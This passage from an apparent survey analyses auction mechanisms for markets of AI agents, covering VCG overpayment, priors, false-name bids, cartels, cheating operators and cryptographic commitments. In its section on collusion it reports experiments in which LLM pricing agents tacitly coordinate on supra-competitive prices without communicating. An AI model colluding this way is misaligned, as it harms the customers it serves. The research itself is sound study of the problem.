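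Choosing a reasonable fixed price takes much less information than a full prior. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can secure at least half the possible gains whenever the median cost is below the median value. The operator can improve on this by letting the agent lower the price, as *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018) proposes. With a cap of 50, an agent whose cost is 30 might offer 40 to attract more clients. The agent then has to guess what clients will pay, but clients still only have to accept or refuse.

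Markets with many traders lose much less. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a method that McAfee published in 1992. If necessary, the operator cancels the least valuable trade and uses its bids to set the prices for the others. Suppose three clients value a summary at 100, 70 and 45, and three agents can write one at costs of 20, 30 and 40. All three trades are worthwhile, but VCG would charge each client 40 and pay each agent 45, for a deficit of 15. If the operator cancels the last trade, it can charge the other two clients 45 each and pay their agents 40 each. The market loses the cancelled trade's surplus of 5, the operator makes 10, and honesty is still a dominant strategy. With one client and one agent, the method would cancel the only trade.

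### Overpayment in chains

VCG can cost the client more than the job is worth, even when the client's value is public. Suppose ten agents can each do a different step of a job at no cost, and no one else can do those steps. The only alternative is another chain of agents that does the whole job for 1 token. If any of the ten dropped out, the client would have to spend that token, so each agent adds 1 to the surplus and VCG pays them 10 in total. If the job is worth 4 tokens to the client, the client loses 6 by taking part.

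If a single owner ran the whole chain and submitted one bid, it would receive only 1 token, which gives owners a reason to split an agent into several. The overpayment would also disappear if each step had its own substitute. For example, if a rival could do any one step for 0.1 tokens, each agent would receive 0.1 and the client would pay 1 in total.

Computer scientists call a mechanism *frugal* if it avoids such overpayment. *Frugal path mechanisms* (2002) showed that VCG can pay many times the actual cost of a chain even when a rival chain is only slightly more expensive. *Beyond VCG* introduced a *frugality ratio* that later work adopted. The ratio is a mechanism's total payment divided by roughly what the client would pay in the cheapest equilibrium of an auction where winners receive their own bids. In that auction the ten agents could ask for at most 1 token in total, so VCG's ratio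 here is 10.

Other truthful mechanisms can overpay less than VCG, but not always by much. In *Frugality in Path Auctions*, Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz consider two chains of the same length. With ten agents in each, VCG pays the winning chain its cost plus ten times the difference in cost between the chains. They prove that every truthful mechanism must, for some costs, pay the winning chain its cost plus at least five times the difference.

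When the rival chain is shorter, the operator can save more by penalising length. *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques*, by Chen, Elkind and colleagues, gives a general way to calculate the penalties. For two separate chains, the method multiplies each chain's total bid by the square root of its number of agents. If a single agent offers to do the whole job for 1 token, the ten-agent chain wins only if its total bid is below 1/√10, or about 0.32. Each of the ten then receives 0.32, and the client pays 3.2 tokens instead of 10. However, if the ten agents' costs added up to 0.5, the operator would hire the single agent even though its cost is 1.

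An operator that knows the distribution of agents' costs can reduce the average payment further. Elkind and colleagues found that for several natural distributions, VCG pays about √n times the actual cost of a chain of n agents. The mechanism with the lowest expected payment exceeds the cost by at most a logarithmic factor, and it also makes honesty a dominant strategy.

Overpayment can also arise when an operator divides work to avoid depending on one supplier. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026) study this in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* for blockchain networks, including ones that recruit computers to run AI models. In one version of their rule, each provider's share is proportional to 1/(bid²). If A and B have costs of 20 and 30 tokens for a full batch of work, A gets 69 per cent and B gets 31 per cent. The payments needed to make truthful bidding optimal then total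 about 64 tokens, compared with 30 if A did everything under the second-price rule. Refusing bids above 50 would cut the total to about 41, but the operator needs some idea of providers' likely costs to choose that cap.

### Three mechanisms that use a prior

The *expected-externality mechanism* balances the budget exactly. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published it in 1979, and Kenneth Arrow found a similar one independently. Each participant receives a payment equal to the average effect of its report on the others, calculated from the prior, and the others fund that payment.

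Suppose again that the client's value v and the agent's cost are uniform between 0 and 100. If the agent reports a cost of r, the client's average gross benefit is 50 − r²/200. If the client reports v, the agent's average cost is v²/200. The client therefore pays the agent

50 − r²/200 + v²/200

and no money is missing or left over. Raising r by 1 token lowers the agent's payment by about r/100. It also makes the agent 1 percentage point less likely to have to work, which saves c/100 if its true cost is c. The two effects cancel when r = c, so honesty is best.

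Some clients may not want to take part, since a client with a value of 0 expects to pay 33.3 tokens for nothing. An agent with a cost of 100 expects to gain 16.7 tokens, but no transfer between the two can leave both without an expected loss, because together they expect to lose 16.7. This equals Myerson and Satterthwaite's smallest subsidy. A company could still use the mechanism among its own departments, because it can order them to take part.

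A client that wants to pay less can use the *optimal auction* that Myerson published in 1981. Let F(c) be the probability that an agent's cost is at most c, and f(c) the density at c. In standard cases, the client should hire an agent only if

c + F(c)/f(c) ≤ value of the task

The second term reflects the extra money the client must offer cheaper agents if it is also willing to hire this one. For a task worth 70 tokens and costs uniform between 0 and 60, the term equals c, so the limit is 35. With one agent, the client makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 35. With several similar agents, it hires the cheapest one if that agent's cost is below 35, and pays the second-lowest cost or 35, whichever is lower. The limit doesn't depend on how many agents compete.

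VCG would pay a lone agent the full 70 and leave the client with no gain. The offer of 35 gives the client an average gain of 20.4, but agents with costs between 35 and 60 would refuse it, even though they could have done the task for less than the 70 it is worth to the client.

In 1988 Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed how an operator can pay even less when types are correlated. Suppose agents A and B often run on the same language model. Each is equally likely to have a cost of 20 or 40 tokens, and their costs match 80 per cent of the time. In a second-price auction for one task, A makes a profit only when its cost is 20 and B's is 40. That profit is 20 tokens, so an agent with a cost of 20 has an expected profit of 4.

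The operator can recover those 4 tokens through a fee that depends on B's report. A pays 5.33 tokens if B reports 20 and receives 1.33 if B reports 40.

| A's true cost | Expected auction profit | Expected fee | Expected net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A can't change its fee, so honesty is still a dominant strategy. If B has the same fee, the client pays only the true cost of the work on average. The fees grow quickly as the correlation weakens. If the costs matched only 55 per cent of the time, A would pay 49.5 tokens when B reported 20 and receive 40.5 when B reported 40, and few owners would accept a bet that large for no expected profit.

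### What a wrong prior costs

A wrong prior can give agents a reason to lie in the expected-externality mechanism. Suppose the client's value lies between 50 and 100, and the agent knows this but the operator doesn't. If the agent's cost is 60, each token it adds to a report of 50 or more makes it 2 percentage points less likely to work, which saves it 1.2 tokens in expected cost. The operator's formula lowers its payment by at most 1 token. The agent therefore does best to report 100 and never work. This earns it 16 tokens more than honesty would, and the market loses every worthwhile trade with that agent.

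Myerson's mechanism stays truthful when the prior is wrong, because an agent has no reason to lie when it can't influence the price. The client just picks a worse price. If costs are uniform between 20 and 60, the best offer for a task worth 70 is 45 instead of 35.

| Actual costs | Offer | Chance of hiring | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | 35 | 58% | 20.4 |
| 20 to 60 | 45 | 63% | 15.6 |
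| 20 to 60 | 35 | 38% | 13.1 |

The error costs the client 2.5 tokens a task on average. Agents whose costs lie between 35 and 45 also lose work.

With Crémer and McLean's fees, agents can choose to stay out if the prior is wrong. If the fees are set on the assumption that A's and B's costs match 80 per cent of the time, but they match only 60 per cent of the time, an agent with a cost of 40 expects to lose 1.3 tokens by taking part.

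Priors are likely to go out of date quickly in a market for AI agents. When a developer releases a cheaper model, many agents' costs can fall on the same day. Suppose costs that ranged from 20 to 60 now range from 10 to 30. A client that keeps offering 45 for its task gains 25 tokens each time, but it could gain 40 by offering 30, which would still attract every agent.

Shared models also make priors harder to estimate. An operator may learn little more about future costs from a hundred agents built on three models than from three independent agents. Crémer and McLean's fees rely on this correlation among agents, but its strength depends on which model each agent uses, and an owner can switch models without announcing it.

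### Relying less on priors

In the 1980s, the economist Robert Wilson argued that mechanism design relied too heavily on assumptions about what participants all know about each other. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris took up this criticism in 2005, asking when a mechanism can work whatever participants believe about one another's types. They found that, with quasi-linear utility and no limit on payments, this is possible only where honesty can be an ex post equilibrium, which for private costs means a dominant strategy. VCG makes honesty a dominant strategy, and result-based payments for a chain of tasks make it an ex post equilibrium, so both meet the requirement. This result can fail when the budget must balance, so an operator may then achieve more by adapting its rule to participants' beliefs.

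An operator can also use recent bids instead of an assumed prior. To keep honesty optimal for agent A, it should set A's price using only other agents' bids. Suppose four other agents recently bid 25, 30, 50 and 55 for similar work, and the task is worth 70.

| Offer to A | Share of the four bids at or below the offer | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 11.25 |
| 30 | 50% | 20 |
| 50 | 75% | 15 |
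| 55 | 100% | 15 |

The operator should offer A 30 tokens. If a new model makes all the agents cheaper, the others' bids fall and the offer follows.

Four bids are a small sample, however, and including A's own past bids would bring back the earlier problem that an honest report now lowers A's pay later. Garimidi and colleagues also observe that when a market runs repeatedly with public bids, participants may learn each other's costs. Agents could then know more about the market than the operator's prior reflects, and in that situation the expected-externality mechanism stops being truthful.

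## Copies, cartels and the market operator

VCG payments make honest reporting the best choice for a participant that acts alone, under one name, in a market whose operator follows the rules. But an owner can run one agent under several names, several owners can agree not to compete, and an operator can alter the reports it receives.

### One agent under several names

Suppose an agent can do a two-step job at a cost of 30 tokens, and its only rival charges 55 for the whole job. Both are certain to succeed. Under VCG the agent receives 55 and makes a profit of 25. Now suppose its owner registers it as two specialists, each offering one step for 15. If either specialist dropped out, the client would have to hire the rival for 55, so each specialist receives 55 minus the other's 15, which is 40. The owner collects 80 tokens for the same work, and its profit doubles to 50.

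The owner can go further and bid zero under both names. Lowering the bid under one name doesn't change that name's payment but raises the other's. With both bids at zero, each name receives 55, and the client pays 110 for a job worth 100. VCG produces the same overpayment in real chains, but here the chain exists only because the owner invented it.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, showed the same weakness in auctions that sell items. Suppose one bidder values each of two items at 7, and a rival values only the pair, at 12. The first bidder wins both items either way, but pays 12 when bidding under one name and 10 when bidding under two, since each name pays 12 − 7 = 5.

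They also proved that no other payment rule solves the problem if the items must always go to whoever values them most. Their argument runs as follows, with numbers added:

1. Two separate bidders want one item each, at 7, and the rival wants the pair at 12. The two should win. Either could have claimed any value above 5 and still won, so a truthful auction can't charge either of them more than 5.
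2. A single bidder that values each item at 7 can pose as those two bidders. To make that pointless, the auction must sell it the pair for at most 10.
3. A bidder that values each item at 5.5 should lose to the rival. But it can claim 7 for each item, win the pair for at most 10, and gain at least 1 token.

VCG is safe from false names when the presence of other bidders never increases the surplus that a new group of bidders adds. Identical items satisfy this condition if each extra item is worth no more to a bidder than the last. Hiring for a single task is also safe, because a second B would only compete away the first one's profit. VCG can be vulnerable to false names when a job's parts are useless without each other.

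False names were already easy to create in 2002, when a bidder needed only another e-mail address. An AI agent's owner can publish a second Agent Card on another web host and run both agents on the same model at the same time, while a human contractor posing as two people would struggle to do both jobs at once. Agent registries tie an identity to a cryptographic key, but Sun and colleagues note that this doesn't limit the influence an owner gains by creating more identities. Names are also easy to abandon. In *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012), a bidder wins under several names and then refuses to pay under some of them. A deposit would discourage this.

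Some systems give each identity influence in proportion to the money it has staked. Kleros, which Sun and colleagues cite, selects jurors for disputes this way, so splitting a stake among several names doesn't improve the owner's chances of being selected. This works for a lottery or a vote, but it doesn't stop the two-specialist trick, because VCG pays each name according to what its absence would cost, however small its stake.

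### The price of making false names pointless

*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) studies owners who pretend that one agent is several. Its rule doubles a team's total bid once for each member after the first, then hires the team with the lowest result. In the two-step example, the agent still receives 55 under one name. If it poses as two specialists that each bid zero, each receives 27.5, so the owner gains nothing. If they bid 15 each, their total of 30 is doubled to 60 and the rival gets the job.

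However, the rule treats real specialists the same as false ones. Two independent agents that each do a step for 15 tokens would also lose to the rival, and the market would waste 25 tokens. The client can also overpay. Suppose a single agent with no costs competes with a chain of ten agents that would do the job for 1 token in total. The rule counts the chain's bid as 512 tokens, and the client pays the single agent that amount. Iwasaki and colleagues prove that the worst overpayment grows about this fast under every rule that resists false names.

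Combinatorial sales have a similar limit. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a theorem that, under reasonable conditions, an auction of m items that resists false names guarantees at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible welfare, or a fifth with nine items. Under some assumptions, VCG keeps a reasonable share of the welfare even when bidders use false names, so an operator may do better by tolerating some false names.

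Garimidi and colleagues propose a truthful rule for dividing work among several agents, but it is vulnerable to *Sybils*, or false identities. In the earlier example with A and B, B's share of the work rises from 31 to 57 per cent if it enters under three names.

Their Sybil-proof alternative is a contest. The client announces a budget, and each agent offers a nonrefundable sum. An agent's share of both the work and the budget equals its share of the total offered. Offering 2 tokens under each of three names has the same effect as offering 6 under one, so an agent gains nothing by using extra names.

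Suppose the budget is 50 and the costs are again 20, 30 and 40. In equilibrium A offers 7.2 tokens, B offers 4.8 and C stays out. A does 60 per cent of the work and B does the rest, at a total cost of 24 instead of the 20 it would cost A to do everything. After subtracting the offers, the client pays 38 tokens, compared with 30 under the second-price rule. Garimidi and colleagues prove that the total cost is at most

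(budget ÷ lowest cost + 3)/4

times the minimum, or 1.375 times here. A larger budget spreads the work more evenly but can waste more.

The contest also does not provide for honest reporting, since agents don't state their costs. Its equilibrium assumes that they know each other's costs. Agents can lose money too. If B mistakenly offered 60, A would lose about 4 tokens by offering 7.2.

### Exact copies in open competition

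Copies with different owners have the opposite effect, because they compete away the winner's profit. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a market where each agent buys a partly finished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent. The last agent collects the client's reward.

In the earlier example of the scanned contract, B extracts the text for 30 tokens, and then either A (for 20) or C (for 40) can write a summary worth 100. The text is therefore worth 80 to A and 60 to C. Suppose B sells it in a second-price auction.

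| Agents that can write the summary | Price of the text | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 80 | −30 |
| A and C | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| A and an exact copy of A | 80 | 0 | 50 |

In 2020 Chang and colleagues proved that such a market can find the best sequence of steps, but they assumed that every agent had an exact copy, so that the full value of each step would pass back to the seller. Gemp and colleagues object that owners would have no reason to copy their own agents or to join a market that leaves them no profit.

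They therefore tested imperfect competition in a simulated chain of translators. The market collapsed when each step had only one possible agent. Buyers paid almost nothing, and the agents before them couldn't cover their costs. An operator could keep the market going by paying sellers the highest bid while charging buyers the second-highest, but at one step this took a subsidy of $0.88 on tasks worth $1. With two agents at each step, whose costs differed slightly, the market recovered under two of the four bidding methods, and with four agents it worked under all of them.

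The main tests with language models used first-price auctions. In one test, agents searched separate collections of documents and sold what they found to an agent that wrote the answer.

| Method | Success rate | Cost per task (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Market, bids rise after a loss and fall after a win | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| Market, bids set by a general learning method | 40.0% | 0.053 |
| One controller using the same small model | 48.4% | 0.035 |
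| One controller using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 |

The better market nearly matched the larger model at a tenth of the cost, and its active agents made a profit. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On mathematics problems, a market scored 74.8 per cent, compared with 72.6 for a controller that chose when to continue working. On questions that require two documents, the market scored 85.0 per cent, compared with 84.8 for a controller, but cost about eight times as much.

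These agents mostly shared one model and differed in their prompts and data, so the tests are better evidence about imperfect copies than about competition between different models. They also don't measure honesty, because small trained networks chose the bids, and in the second-price versions Gemp and colleagues fixed each bid at the agent's estimated value.

### Agreements not to compete

Owners who compete away each other's profits have a reason to form a cartel. In the original market, C's surplus of 55 limits B's expected payment to 35 tokens. If C withdraws, A's surplus of 30 takes its place, and B's expected payment rises to 60 tokens. The client keeps 30 tokens instead of 55. B can make both owners better off by giving C part of the extra 25 tokens, since C would have earned nothing by competing.

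C also has no reason to break the agreement. If it returned and reported honestly, it would still lose to B. If it exaggerated to win, it would give up 60 tokens for a job worth 55 to it. A first-price rule makes the cartel less stable. B would have to lower its offer to profit from C's absence, for example by leaving the client just 31 tokens. C could then offer the client 32, take the job and earn 23 on average.

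An operator can limit the damage by announcing a minimum surplus for the client. If the minimum is 50, C's withdrawal raises B's expected payment by only 5 tokens. Honesty remains optimal because B can't influence the minimum. But if the best available agent has a surplus of 45, the client hires nobody, even though the job was worth doing.

### Collusion without communication

Experiments with language models show that sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly, and made the agents patient by telling them to maximise profit over a long period.

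| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Prices eventually fell as the number of sellers increased, though they were higher with three sellers than with two. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

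*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared models from different companies in markets with four sellers. The sellers could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, four of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72 per cent, and four of a small DeepSeek model captured 24 per cent. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none, but customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

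On average, markets that mixed models were no less collusive than single-model ones, although the market with one seller of each model was less collusive. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined. Gemini profited less from this than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers. Lee also cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs using the same model colluded no more strongly than mixed pairs.

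Agents built on one model can therefore coordinate on high prices without communicating, but they don't always do so, and agents built on different models can also coordinate. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a sealed-bid test of twenty models. It found a correlation of only 0.053 between the unexplained parts of bids by two deployments of the same model, and almost no correlation between different models. Even the small same-model correlation vanished at a common setting for randomness. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to each other in ordinary language.

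This is only indirect evidence about VCG markets. The sellers in Keppo's and Lee's studies set their own prices. Under VCG, the losing agents would have to understate their surplus to raise the winner's pay, which they might do if they took turns winning. Lee's experiment also used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

### An operator that changes the bids

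An operator can also cheat. Under the result-based rule, B in effect buys the job for 55 tokens, C's surplus. Suppose the operator sees B's report of 60, invents a rival with a surplus of 59 and charges B 59 instead. It gives the client 55 and keeps 4. B sees only its own terms, which an honest auction could also have produced. An operator that earns a commission on payments to agents might instead hide C's report, which would raise B's expected payment to 60 at the client's expense.

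If B suspects that the operator will always invent a rival just below B's report, honesty is no longer B's best choice. B would do better to report a surplus of 56, which would still beat C and leave B about 4 tokens.

Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction *credible* if its operator can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder could detect. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) summarises Akbarpour and Li's theorem that no single-item auction with one round of sealed bids can simultaneously earn the most possible revenue, make honesty a dominant strategy and be credible. The following auctions all earn the most possible revenue if bidders' values come independently from the same standard distribution and the operator sets the right minimum price.

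| Auction | One sealed round | Honesty is dominant | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Rising clock | no | yes | yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner can check the price because it is the winner's own bid. In a clock auction, the operator could use fake bidders to keep the price rising, but it would risk losing the sale because it doesn't know when the last real bidder will leave.

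Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, argue that AI agents suit the first-price rule. The wrong agent may win, but the market still achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible surplus on average. The guarantee rises to 82 per cent if at least two agents always have a surplus of at least half the average best surplus. Such close competition is plausible where owners use similar models. Trivedi and colleagues also suggest that an operator enter its own model to keep bids competitive. But an operator that sees every bid and competes for the work has another reason to cheat.

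Lovén and colleagues extend the theorem to markets where agents buy services that share capacity. In their example, either of two agents can use up to 2 units of a server, but together they can use only 3. Agent 1 bids 10 per unit and gets 2 units, while agent 2 bids 5 and gets 1. Agent 1 should pay 5, the value of the unit that agent 2 loses. If the operator pretends that agent 2 bid 6, it can raise agent 1's payment to 6 without inventing a bidder or changing who gets what.

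The three properties again can't hold together in one sealed round if agents realistically compete for the same capacity. The operator gained little by cheating in the markets Lovén and colleagues calculated. Altering a real bid brought it at most 0.02 per cent of the expected total value, and inventing bidders brought between 0.9 and 2.2 per cent. The greater danger is that agents stop reporting honestly once they distrust the operator.

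### Public logs and sealed commitments

Cryptography can prevent an operator from inventing a bid after seeing the others. Each bidder first publishes a *commitment*, a coded version of its bid that hides the number but prevents the bidder from changing it. When everyone has committed, the bidders reveal their bids, and anyone can recalculate the winner and the price. An operator could still commit several invented bids and reveal only the most profitable one, so each bidder must put down a deposit, which it loses if it doesn't reveal its bid.

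According to Lovén and colleagues, Ferreira and Weinberg showed that an auction of this kind can have all three properties for certain distributions of values. The theorem does not apply to it because it takes more than one round. Ferreira and Weinberg's version used a blockchain, but Chitra and colleagues later showed that any public broadcast channel works.

A public log must also establish who the bidders are. Lovén and colleagues tested software that checks such a log. It rejected every kind of tampering that their proof covers, but it accepted an invented bidder when it did not check bidders against a list of genuine participants. An operator that can register false names in advance can therefore still influence prices, although it must choose its bids before it sees the other bids.

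Another remedy is to remove the operator's motive by paying it a fixed fee and sending agents' payments directly to the suppliers. Lovén and colleagues find that this protection fails if the operator owns even a small stake in a supplier. It also doesn't stop a supplier from raising the price by understating its capacity.

Publishing every bid can help a cartel, because its members can then check that the others kept their promises. In a study by Keppo and colleagues, sellers colluded less when one of them had limited access to price data. An operator could instead publish a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the price correctly from the committed bids, without revealing the bids themselves.
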